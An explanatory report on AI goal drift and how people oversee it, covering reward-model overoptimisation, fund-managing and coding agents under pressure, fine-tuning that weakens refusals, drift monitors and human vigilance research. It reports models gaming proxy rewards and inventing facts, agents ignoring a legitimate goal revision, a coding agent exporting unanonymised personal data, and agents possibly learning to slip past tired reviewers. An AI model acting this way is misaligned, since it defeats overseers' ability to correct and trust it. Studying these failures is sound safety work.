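EleutherAI had to guess how often misbehaviour passes from one AI system to the next, because nobody had measured it. Experiments can measure parts of the problem. Researchers give a system a purpose, so they know what it should be doing, and then watch it under conditions that might make it drift from that purpose.

### True reward peaks while the proxy keeps rising

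People cannot judge every answer a chatbot gives during training, so developers train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and then train the chatbot to score well on it. The reward model is a proxy for human preferences. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a system is optimised too far against this proxy.

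Human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They treated its score, the "gold" reward, as the purpose. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its preferences to serve as proxies, and optimised language models against each proxy in two ways. In *best-of-n*, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In *reinforcement learning*, training changes the language model so that it writes higher-scoring answers.

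Let d be the distance between the optimised model's answers and the original model's. (It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.) Gold reward started at zero and followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α reflects how much early optimisation helps, and β how quickly the benefit wears off. Gold reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β ln d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). The proxy score keeps rising past both points, roughly in proportion to d. Gold reward falls back to its starting value at twice the peak distance with best-of-n, and at 2.7 times the peak distance with reinforcement learning.

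The next table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25, for best-of-n.

| Answers to choose from | Distance d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 2 | 1 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000.

An overseer who saw only the proxy score could not have detected the peak. Someone reading the answers might have noticed a symptom, because Gao and colleagues had seen optimised models write very long answers when short ones would have been better. But a company would need fresh human judgements at several stages of training to find the peak itself. The experiment leaves out the mistakes people make when judging answers, because the gold model was right by definition.

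*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula for the curve also fits methods that train on people's preferences directly, without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, the height of the peak rose with the square root of the logarithm of the number of human comparisons used to train the proxy. Under this relationship, going from 600 comparisons to about 10,000 gives half the improvement of going from 600 to 300,000. Buying more comparisons therefore delays the peak, but each further improvement costs much more than the last.

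True reward does not always fall after it stops rising. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the counterexample of a proxy that overstates every answer's value by the same amount. The proxy still ranks answers correctly, so optimising it does no harm. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) found a plateau in models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, which they attribute to a standard penalty that discourages a model from moving far from its starting point. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, between 41% and 66% of the rise in proxy score had no matching rise in gold reward. In one run this share rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600, and gold reward peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat.

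Average reward can stay flat while behaviour gets worse in particular ways. One of the proxies in that study favoured confident details. In 97% to 100% of test questions, models trained on it invented facts about laws, towns and studies that do not exist, though they had already done so in 83% to 95% before this training. Another proxy favoured signs of diligence, such as advice on how to look something up. Models trained on it left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%. A regular user would notice that a chatbot had stopped answering, but would catch the invented details only by checking them.

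A model's outputs can look better while becoming less accurate. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained for legal reasoning lost 43 percentage points of accuracy on 320 test cases. It got 141 cases wrong that it had previously got right, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Meanwhile, its answers gained citations and legal jargon and grew by an average of 86 words. In a separate set of early tests, accuracy fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, so an overseer who waited until halfway to check would have been far too late.

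Developers can respond by retraining the proxy on new judgements as the system changes. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that each round of retraining reduced over-optimisation, but the improvements began to level off after three rounds. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) tested a proxy that learned only numerical scores from a stronger model. Each update brought the proxy back into agreement with the stronger model, but the system over-optimised it again within 200 steps each time. A proxy that also learned from the stronger model's written comments was less prone to over-optimisation.

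In Wang and colleagues' experiment, frequent audits with small penalties worked better than rare audits with large ones. On a random share of answers, they replaced the proxy's score with the gold score and penalised the system for reward it had not earned. They kept the expected penalty the same at each audit rate. When they audited 20% of answers, AI judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 71.4% of the time. When they audited 2%, with penalties ten times as large, the figure was 67.2%, barely above the 66.6% without audits. Wang and colleagues think part of the difference arose because rare, large penalties make the training signal erratic, so the result may not carry over to audits of people or companies.

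### A fund manager with a rival goal

An AI agent can also depart from its purpose during one long task, without any training. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. They used the system prompt (the standing instructions an agent receives at the start) to tell each agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. No stock served both goals. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received news articles and emails containing arguments for the rival goal but no orders to switch.

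Arike and colleagues compared each run with a baseline run that had no such pressure:

drift through action = share of budget spent on the assigned goal in the baseline run − the same share under pressure

An agent that spent 80% of its budget on the assigned goal in the baseline run and 60% under pressure scored 0.2. The score could not go below zero. A second score, for drift through inaction, measured how many unsuitable stocks the agent failed to sell.

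The four models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, each tested 20 times per condition. When the prompt only stated the goal, agents told to seek profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents told to cut emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal" nearly eliminated drift, so even a very large effect can depend on a sentence or two of instruction.

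The stronger wording was not enough in another test, where the agent first pursued profit as a means of cutting emissions later and then had to recognise when to switch. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above zero for drift through action in 240 runs, but in the hardest conditions it sometimes kept stocks it should have sold. All the models drifted more through inaction than through action.

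To find out why, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless filler of the same length, and most drift scores fell sharply. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's past replies with nonsense, drift grew with the number of replies replaced. These results suggest that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, and that length alone matters less. This explanation is tentative because most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

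A person who knew the assigned goal could have spotted the wrong purchases in the trading record within a quarter or two. A failure to sell is harder to spot because it leaves no entry in the record, so the overseer has to compare the whole portfolio with what it should contain. Questioning the agents at the end also helped reveal drift, because the models that drifted most were the ones that most often named the wrong goal. However, these agents had no evident reason to hide a change of goal, and an overseer could not rely on agents with such a reason to answer as honestly.

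### Newer agents and inherited drift

A year later, most of this drift had disappeared. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) repeated the pressure test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of the newer models drifted over 30 quarters. GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, still did.

The newer models did worse when they took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already let drift from its goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before answering usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. When the test also required models to switch goals after 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten quarters. Many of the others put new money into the right stocks but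 kept the wrong ones they had inherited.

This is a small, measured case of self-propagation, as defined in EleutherAI's model, in which the conversation history carried the misbehaviour from one system to another. An overseer who tested each new model without that history would have approved several that then continued their predecessor's mistakes.

In a further test, Menon and colleagues rewrote the system prompt halfway through a run, changing the goal from profit to low emissions. Although this was a legitimate revision by the people in charge, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit. A comparison with their earlier behaviour would have shown no change.

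Some apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5 mini followed its goal consistently only when the prompt stated that the budget included stocks already held. The assigned goal also affects how drift should be interpreted. In a simulated emergency room, Menon and colleagues told agents to put insured patients first, while patients' deaths and messages from administrators pressured them to deviate. An agent that began treating the sickest patients first would be scored as drifting, although many people would prefer its new priorities. The effect of an inherited history also varied greatly between the hospital and the fund, so results from one setting are a poor guide to another.

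### Coding agents that abandon a rule

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) moved the test to software in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*. An agent had to complete 12 programming tasks in a row while following a rule in its instructions. One rule required it to save time by using stored login information instead of rechecking a user's access before each sensitive operation. The code contained comments against the rule, some written as friendly tips and others as stern warnings from security or legal staff. The researchers ran each condition ten times with GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1, and used a simple text search to check whether each piece of code followed the rule.

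Under pressure to put security before speed, GPT-5 mini broke the rule in every run by the ninth task, although an AI judge looking for deliberate violations had found none at the start. The other two models rarely broke it. In general, GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 abandoned rules that conflicted with security or privacy much more readily than rules that protected either. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted in the more worrying direction, exporting personal data without anonymising it after comments that this would improve accuracy.

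Each violation was visible in a line of code, and Grok sometimes announced what it was doing, but a reviewer who did not know the rule might well have approved the more secure version. According to *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), goal drift is hard to catch as it happens because it emerges gradually from actions that each look plausible.

The score also counts as drift some behaviour that a sensible employee might defend. The strongest comments stated that lawyers had banned the practice the agent's instructions required. An engineer who read this would probably stop and ask which instruction still applied, but the agent had no one to ask. The test treated an outright refusal as neither obedience nor violation.

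### Drift that levels off, and drift that comes suddenly

Drift can stay roughly stable over a long interaction. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) told small open models to write exactly three bullet points in a formal tone, then asked turn after turn for conflicting changes, such as a more conversational style. They also had models play customers of a shop or an airline, each with a goal. They measured drift as the KL divergence between each model's word probabilities and those of GPT-4.1 with the original goal in its context. Over eight to ten turns, the divergence fluctuated around a steady level. Reminders of the goal lowered that level, from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B.

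To estimate the steady level, Dongre and colleagues checked whether a large divergence tended to shrink on the next turn. Chance alone can produce this pattern in such a short series, because a lower reading usually follows an unusually high one. Much of the divergence was a constant gap rather than drift. It was present from the start, because a small model and GPT-4.1 choose different words even when both follow their instructions. The study is good evidence against inevitable decay over ten turns, but weak evidence about what happens over a thousand. A reader could have seen the worst lapses in the writing task by counting bullet points.

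Much longer runs can fail without a gradual decline. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes Vending-Bench, in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model in some runs fell into a loop of confused behaviour, from which it rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly connected to the agent's working memory filling up. An overseer would easily see such a collapse, but earlier performance might give little warning of it.

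A loss of instructions can be much harder to see. When an agent's history grows too long, the software around it often replaces older parts with a summary. *Governance Decay* (2026) found that these summaries can silently drop the rules a company has added, while the agent keeps the general safety norms that standard tests examine. The agent would therefore still pass those tests. The paper's remedy is to keep the company's rules outside the text that the software summarises, which takes little effort. An overseer could also search each summary for the rules, which would be quicker than waiting for the agent to break one.

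### Drift through further training

Companies often adapt a finished model to their own work by *fine-tuning* it, or training it further on a smaller set of examples. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested whether this weakens a model's refusal to help with harmful requests. They gave 330 such requests to Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo before and after fine-tuning, and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than 20 cents and made it follow nearly any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning on ordinary collections of harmless instructions also weakened both models' safety, though less severely.

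Qi and colleagues worried most about harmless fine-tuning because people are less likely to notice its effects. A school that adapts a chatbot for its pupils will test whether it explains algebra well, but may trust the original developer's work on safety. In later experiments, reported in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples substantially disrupted refusals. Choosing examples that conflicted less with the model's safety training reduced the damage without preventing it. In one comparison, this lowered the share of attacks that succeeded from 83% to 54%, but the model had resisted all of them before fine-tuning.

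A model's parameters can drift steadily for some time before its answers become much less safe. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) tracked a model's parameters at each step of fine-tuning on harmless data. They moved steadily in a direction associated with unsafe behaviour, but most of the loss of safety came only after they had moved a long way, when the safety score fell from about 5 to below 1. A team that tested only the model's answers could see good results until shortly before the fall, but a team that also tracked the parameters might get an earlier warning.

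In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) tested whether people can see such a change in the answers. They fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese. An automatic safety classifier then flagged 17.9% of its Korean answers to harmful requests, up from 5.2%, but detected no change in English. The rise in Korean was about as large when the training data contained no Korean, so a company that checked only the languages it had trained on could miss it.

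Native Korean speakers then judged answers from both versions without knowing which was which. Three readers from outside the team found rises of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 percentage points, compared with the classifier's 14.1. One of the researchers had earlier read answers to two sets of requests, one of 94 and one of 145, and detected no rise in either. The classifier probably overstated the change, because the share of Korean answers to harmless requests that it flagged was also 5.5 points higher for the fine-tuned model.

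People could see the drift only by reading hundreds of answers in the right language and comparing the two versions. At the rates the classifier measured, someone who read 20 answers from each version would expect about one bad answer before fine-tuning and three or four after, a difference that could easily be chance. Nikkumbh and colleagues also tried to prevent the damage by adding five copies of a few dozen of the model's original refusals to the training data. This reduced the rise in bad answers, but the model then refused more harmless requests.

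### SAHOO's three safeguards

The fine-tuning experiments compared a model before and after one round of training. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to monitor a system through up to 20 rounds of improvement. In each round, Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, received feedback on its answer to a question and tried again. The 189 questions covered programming, school mathematics and facts that people often get wrong. Each round changed the prompt but not the model's parameters, so the model was only revising its answers, which is a much milder process than an AI system rebuilding itself.

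Their *Goal Drift Index* compares each new answer with the first one:

index = 0.38 × change in meaning + 0.29 × change in distribution + 0.21 × change in structure + 0.12 × change in vocabulary

The change in meaning is calculated from numerical representations of the two texts. The change in distribution measures how far the recent answers as a group have moved from the original ones. Structure covers features such as length, lists and code blocks. Sahoo and colleagues set the weights and an alarm threshold of 0.44 using a small set of calibration tasks where people had marked examples of drift.

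The first safeguard stops the process when the index passes its threshold. The second checks each answer against explicit rules, such as writing valid code and not inventing facts. It lists any broken rules in the next prompt, but stops the process only if an answer breaks all the rules. The third estimates the risk that quality will fall back from its earlier best, and stops the process if that risk is too high.

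Quality scores rose by 18.3% in programming, 16.8% in mathematics and 3.8% on factual questions. The rule checks found no violations in programming or mathematics, but they found 170 on factual questions, including 91 fabrications and 48 cases of overconfidence. The average index there was still only 0.354, well below the threshold, and the rule checks usually did not stop the process. The third safeguard flagged one task in which the model kept alternating between two approaches. That task accounted for 117 of the 170 falls in quality.

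The formula shows why the index can miss an invented fact and flag an improvement. Suppose an answer changes only the date of a treaty, from the right year to a wrong one. The changes might be 0.01 in meaning, 0.05 in vocabulary and zero in the rest, for an index of about 0.01. If the model instead replaces a clumsy program with a correct one that looks very different, changes of 0.2 in meaning, 0.4 in distribution, 1.0 in structure and 0.7 in vocabulary would give an index of 0.49 and set off the alarm. A person would have to look up the treaty to catch the first change, and could run the program to confirm that the second was an improvement.

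The study provides little evidence that the safeguards reduced drift, because Sahoo and colleagues never ran the process without them. They also give two different figures, 27.5% and 91.5%, for the share of tasks that settled on a stable answer within 20 rounds. Their count of 173 tasks out of 189 matches the higher figure.

### Purpose or baseline

The measures in these experiments fall into a rough order by how much they require people to say what a system is for.

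| Measure | What researchers compare | Does it need a stated purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward against proxy reward (Gao, Wang) | Two scores for the same answers | Yes, in the form of a trusted judge |
| Rule violations (Saebo) | Code with a written rule | Yes |
| Goal drift scores (Arike) | Investments under pressure with an undisturbed run | Yes, and a baseline |
| Flagged answers (Qi, Nikkumbh) | Answers before and after training | Yes, a safety standard, and a baseline |
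| Divergence from a reference model (Dongre) | Word probabilities with GPT-4.1's | Only through the reference model, which sees the goal |
| Goal Drift Index (Sahoo) | Each answer with the first answer | No, once people have set the weights and threshold |
| Movement of parameters | A model with its earlier version | Not for the amount of movement, but yes to tell which directions are unsafe |

Overseers can use a measure that needs only a baseline even before they have agreed on a purpose. But it flags change of any kind, including improvements such as the rewritten program. It can also give a perfect score to an agent that ignores a legitimate revision of its goal, as Qwen3-235B did when the goal changed from profit to low emissions.

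A measure based on a stated purpose avoids these errors as long as the statement is right and up to date. It will count the emergency-room agent's concern for the sickest patients as drift until someone changes the goal. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) finds no standard criterion for goal drift and describes telling drift from acceptable adaptation, such as new priorities after new intelligence, as an open challenge. Overseers can reduce the problem by using a baseline measure to select cases for people to judge against the purpose. Those people can also judge a random sample of the remaining cases to catch the wrong dates.

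### From thirty steps to months of use

The experiments with assigned goals are short and unusually clear. The agent goes through thirty simulated quarters, or seven and a half years, in a single conversation. Its goal fits in a sentence, the rival goal is the exact opposite, and it receives arguments for switching more often than it would at all but a few real funds. A deployed system usually has a vaguer purpose and faces weaker pressure, but for far longer. None of these experiments includes users who adapt to the system or overseers who get used to what they see.

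The tests therefore show how drift can happen better than they show how often it does. Agents in real use do take over other agents' work, lose instructions when software summarises their history, and go through further fine-tuning. A company can check for each of these routes to drift without knowing how common it is.

Results that show no drift are also weaker evidence than they seem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift through action in 240 runs. If those runs were independent, the true rate could still be as high as about one run in 80. At that rate, a company that started 100 such tasks a day might see about one drift a day, even before allowing for differences between the test and real work.

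Overseers could get more relevant evidence by repeating a short test every week on an agent in use, starting each time from a copy of its history and current instructions. They could also run the test on a fresh copy of the agent for comparison. If only the agent in use got worse, the cause would probably be its history or instructions. If both got worse, the overseers should check the model or the test first.

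## Experiments on people who watch for slow change

Even with a weekly test, people have to recognise a bad trend in the results, correct it by the right amount and stay alert for the next one. Psychologists have tested each of these abilities, though mostly on students and with simple tasks.

### Standards that move with the examples

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, tested whether people can keep a category constant while the mix of examples changes. In their first study, 21 Harvard students looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and decided whether each was blue. For some students, half of the dots came from the blue end throughout. For the others, that share fell from 50% to 6% after the first 200 dots. By the end, students who saw few blue dots were calling some dots blue that they had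 earlier called not blue, while students who saw a steady mix judged much as they had at the start.

More complex judgements shifted too. In a study of 48 students, those who saw threatening faces become rare began to call milder faces threatening. In another, 84 students played members of an ethics board and read 240 research proposals. When the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, students rejected more of the doubtful ones. (One doubtful proposal was to give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it would really cause itching.)

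An overseer who has reduced a problem may therefore go on seeing as much of it as before. Drift instead makes bad examples more common, and Levari and colleagues tested an increase only once, with 22 students. When the share of dots from the blue end rose from 6% to 50%, students became less likely to call a dot blue. If reviewers behave the same way, they will stop counting the milder cases as a video feed fills up with clips that delay giving answers, so the feed will seem to have changed less than it has. This is plausible, but it extrapolates far from a small study of coloured dots.

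The shift appeared even among students who had been warned that blue dots would become rarer. In a study of 91 students, the researchers told some to answer consistently, gave others the same instruction and a chance of a $10 bonus for following it, and gave the rest no instruction. The coefficient for the shift in their statistical model was 22.0 without any instruction, 27.8 with the instruction alone and 15.3 with the instruction and the bonus. These coefficients do not convert into a simple percentage of changed answers. Money may have reduced the shift by about 30%, but the instruction alone did not reduce it. In a further study of 37 students, a sudden fall in blue dots had about the same effect as a gradual one.

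Other researchers have extended the finding. Dolan (2022), in *New research suggests a basic cognitive mechanism underlies the normalization*, reports that seeing mostly thin bodies changed what people considered a normal weight for women. Direct replications by independent teams would be welcome. FORRT lists the original paper as a candidate in *Prevalence-induced concept change*, a page on a site for planning replications, and asks for collaborators.

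Rarity can also have the opposite effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that people who search for rare targets usually become more reluctant to call an ambiguous item a target, and miss more real ones. Rating every clip resembles Levari's task, while scanning a long log for a single bad action is closer to a search. As problems become rare, a reviewer who rates clips might therefore see too many, and one who scans logs might see too few.

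### Gradual and sudden misconduct

A slow decline seems easier to miss than a sudden one. Gino and Bazerman (2009) reported the best-known experiment on this in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*. In their first study, 76 people looked at pictures of jars that held about $10 in pennies, and approved or rejected an estimate of the amount. Half saw accurate estimates for ten rounds and then a jump to $14, while the other half saw the estimates rise by about 40 cents a round to $14. Over the last six rounds, when everyone saw the same inflated estimates, people approved 52% of them after the gradual rise and 24% after the jump. In a second study, with 74 people, the figures were 43% and 12%.

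Approvers also had a conflict of interest. They earned 4% of any estimate they approved, or 56 cents on $14, and faced a one-in-ten chance of a $5 fine, or 50 cents on average. Approving an estimate they knew to be false therefore paid slightly more than rejecting it.

A direct replication did not confirm the results, Bazerman wrote in February 2025 on Many Co-Authors, a site where Gino's co-authors describe the data behind their joint papers. Bazerman, who took part in the replication, no longer stands by the paper's claims. According to *The Fraudulent Science of Success*, a Harvard Business School investigation concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct in four other papers. Gino maintains her innocence, as Bazerman notes in *Inside an Academic Scandal* (2025). The failed replication is reason enough not to rely on the 2009 figures.

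Experiments disagree on whether people are more likely to act dishonestly when change is gradual. *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* reports four experiments in which people were more likely to commit severe corruption when the opportunity came suddenly than when they had worked up to it through minor acts. In an experiment described in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, people cheated at double the rate when the opportunities grew gradually. Neither study tested how people judge someone else's behaviour. Case histories of organisations that came to accept growing risks, which sociologists call the normalisation of deviance, suggest that gradual change matters, but they cannot separate its effect from those of pressure, money and rank.

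### Weather that stops seeming unusual

Moore, Obradovich and Lehner (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, looked for shifting standards outside the laboratory, using more than two billion US social media posts to find out when people remark on the temperature. People compared the weather with that of roughly two to eight years earlier, instead of with a longer history. If an unusual temperature kept returning, they soon stopped mentioning it.

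However, Moore and colleagues found that the tone of posts during unusual temperatures stayed as negative as before, so people had stopped remarking on the weather without getting used to it. A company that relies on complaints could be misled in the same way, because viewers of a worsening feed might complain less each year even though they like it no better. Only a survey that repeats the same question would reveal this.

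A moving baseline can hide any amount of steady drift. Suppose regret among viewers rises by 2 points a year, and managers compare each year with what they remember from two to eight years earlier. The middle of that period is five years back, so they always see a rise of about 10 points, even after 20 years, when the total rise is 40. In climate projections, Moore and colleagues found that temperatures measured against such a baseline would barely be distinguishable from zero at any time this century, despite large warming. The study is observational, and people may still notice something but stop posting about it because it bores them.

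Overseers can make a trend easier to see by changing how they display it. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed 799 people the climate record of a town. Some saw a chart of winter temperatures, and others saw a chart of whether the town's lake froze each year. Both charts reflected the same underlying trend. People who saw the lake chart consistently rated the effects of climate change as more severe and more noticeable, according to PreventionWeb's *How clear and simple data visualizations bring climate crisis home*. A follow-up with 398 people suggested that yes-or-no data create an illusion of a sudden shift. *Informing the Boiling Frog* recommends that policymakers and journalists use such displays, for example to show the disappearance of white Christmases.

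The video company could mark each month in which more than a quarter of viewers regretted their time on the site. But people who believe a change was sudden may look for a single cause on a single date, and restore a version of the software that had already drifted. A yes-or-no record also loses information. If readings follow a bell curve, recording only whether each is above or below the old average keeps about 64% of the information about a small shift, so a control chart would need over 50% more readings to detect it. The company would do better to run its alarm on the full figures and use the yes-or-no record to persuade managers. The experiments measured how serious people thought a trend was, not whether they would detect one sooner.

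### Correcting after a delay

Once people recognise drift, they still have to correct it by the right amount. In *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1989), John Sterman, a management researcher at MIT, used a board game about beer to test how well people do this. Four players run a shop, a wholesaler, a distributor and a brewery. Each week they fill the orders they receive and place their own with the next business up the chain, but the beer takes several weeks to arrive. Keeping a case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and failing to supply one costs a dollar. Customer demand changes only once, early in the game, when it rises from four cases a week to eight.

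Sterman analysed 11 games with 44 players. The teams' costs averaged about $2,000, roughly ten times the cost under a well-tuned ordering rule. When stocks ran low, players ordered more, saw nothing arrive and ordered again, until far too much beer arrived at once. Their orders suggested that they gave beer already on its way about a third of the weight they gave the current shortage. This is the same mistake as in the delayed-correction equation, where engineers react to each report without subtracting the corrections they have already made. Afterwards, many players blamed large swings in customer demand that had not happened.

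Practice helps only to a limited extent. In *Boom, Bust, and Failures to Learn in Experimental Markets* (1993), Mark Paich and Sterman had people manage a new product over repeated trials. Average scores improved, but experience did not reduce the damage from more complicated feedback. In experiments by the Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer, players sent crews to fight a simulated forest fire. They did worse when the crews' reports arrived late, and had trouble learning to allow for the delay.

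### Staying ready to step in

Sterman's players had to make a decision every week, but the overseer of a system that usually works may have nothing to do for months. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that this makes the job harder. Designers automate what they can and leave people to watch for faults and take over when the automatic system fails. Without regular practice, these operators lose their skills, and they know less about the current state of the plant than if they had been running it. They are therefore poorly prepared for the unusual situations in which they have to take over.

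Bainbridge also noticed that an automatic controller can hide a slow fault by compensating for it. The readings stay normal until the controller reaches its limit, and by then the trend may be beyond anyone's control. People also find it very hard to keep watching closely for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens. Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand briefly in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impossible.

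Doctors who use AI may lose skill in this way. In 2025 Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared colonoscopies at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced an AI system that points out possible growths. They looked only at procedures performed without the AI, in 1,443 patients. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% before the system arrived to 22.4% afterwards. The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. The comparison relied on records from before the AI arrived, so a company that introduces an AI agent without first measuring its reviewers' performance will not be able to make a similar one.

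### People who supervise AI agents

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. Their central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". Supervising an agent takes attention, knowledge of the task and a clear picture of what the agent is doing, and they argue that current agents weaken all three.

An agent's user is often also its overseer, and has to pursue their own goal while checking plans, tool calls and intermediate results that arrive faster than they can read them. The agent periodically asks for permission, and after many requests people stop looking closely at what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues call this *approval fatigue*. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also describes people coming to approve requests reflexively, and warns that this can begin long before any failure gets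 past them.

The direct evidence is more about how people review agents' work than about what they miss. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its automatic tests. These shortcuts save time, but they fail when the plan is misleading or the tests are incomplete. Another study they cite, by Catalan and colleagues, takes its title from the remark "I'm not reading all of that". None of this evidence shows what share of an agent's errors reviewers catch, or how that share changes over months of use.

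Much of the remaining evidence comes from other tasks. Mitchell and colleagues mention an experiment in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker connectivity between brain regions. Weaker connectivity may be a sign of less effort, but it doesn't measure how well people can review an agent's work. Research on chatbots is more relevant to oversight. Users prefer and trust models that flatter them, and in some real conversations they gave good ratings while their beliefs or actions became less in line with reality. A company therefore can't assume that satisfied users are careful overseers.

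Mitchell and colleagues fear that training could make matters worse. A tired overseer approves a plan because it reads fluently. If the developer then trains the agent on approvals, the agent may learn to write confident, simplified plans that are easy to skim, which makes overseers even less careful. It might also learn which failures people rarely check for. Approval is a proxy for well-checked work, and it becomes less reliable as the process tires the overseers who give it. Each step is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present the whole loop as a possibility they have not observed.

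Mitchell and colleagues also answer several objections, including that people might adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. This difference may make adaptation harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. Developers could learn which requests deserve attention, and a monthly record of missed errors would show whether they had.

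Better explanations are another possible answer. Mitchell and colleagues accept that these would help, but users rarely study them in detail, and a wrong explanation can make a wrong action more convincing. A third objection is that well-aligned agents will need little oversight. The work on rare targets is a reason for caution here, because overseers may be more likely to miss each mistake when an agent makes fewer of them.

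### Tested and untested remedies

Mitchell and colleagues collect remedies for agent developers and for organisations that use agents. They recommend combining several, because each addresses a different weakness. The next table shows the support for the main ones and for those suggested by the experiments above.

| Remedy | Status |
|---|---|
| Warning people that their standards may shift | Tested by Levari and colleagues; did not prevent the shift |
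| Asking people to rate the same examples again | Tested in the laboratory; reveals the shift but does not prevent it |
| Yes-or-no displays of a trend | Tested by Liu and colleagues with climate data; made change seem more serious |
| Making people think before they accept AI advice | Tested on single decisions; reduced overreliance |
| Regular breaks | Tested in laboratory watching tasks |
| Planted errors | In use in airport baggage screening; proposed for agents |
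| Regular work without AI | Proposed by Bainbridge and by Mitchell and colleagues |
| Fewer approval requests, reviewed in batches | Proposed for approval fatigue |
| Fresh reviewers and scheduled comparisons | Proposed; the experiments on standards give indirect support |
| Checking whether an agent's style changes as its overseer tires | Newly proposed by Mitchell and colleagues |

The best evidence that a remedy improves people's use of AI comes from Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021). They gave 199 people AI advice on a series of decisions. Some had to decide for themselves before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. These measures reduced people's reliance on wrong advice more than explanations alone did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most. Staff who choose their own tools may therefore pick the ones that protect them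 least. The experiment did not follow anyone for months, so we don't know whether the benefit fades once people get used to the extra step.

Levari and colleagues' method is a good way to check whether standards have moved. They compared people's answers to similar examples early and late in a session, and found a change that instructions had failed to prevent. The video company can do the same over years with its stored clips. It could mix old and new clips and remove the dates, so that reviewers judge both without knowing which is which, as Nikkumbh and colleagues' Korean readers did. New reviewers can also help because they haven't spent months watching the current mix, although one who watches the site at home every evening may have adapted already.

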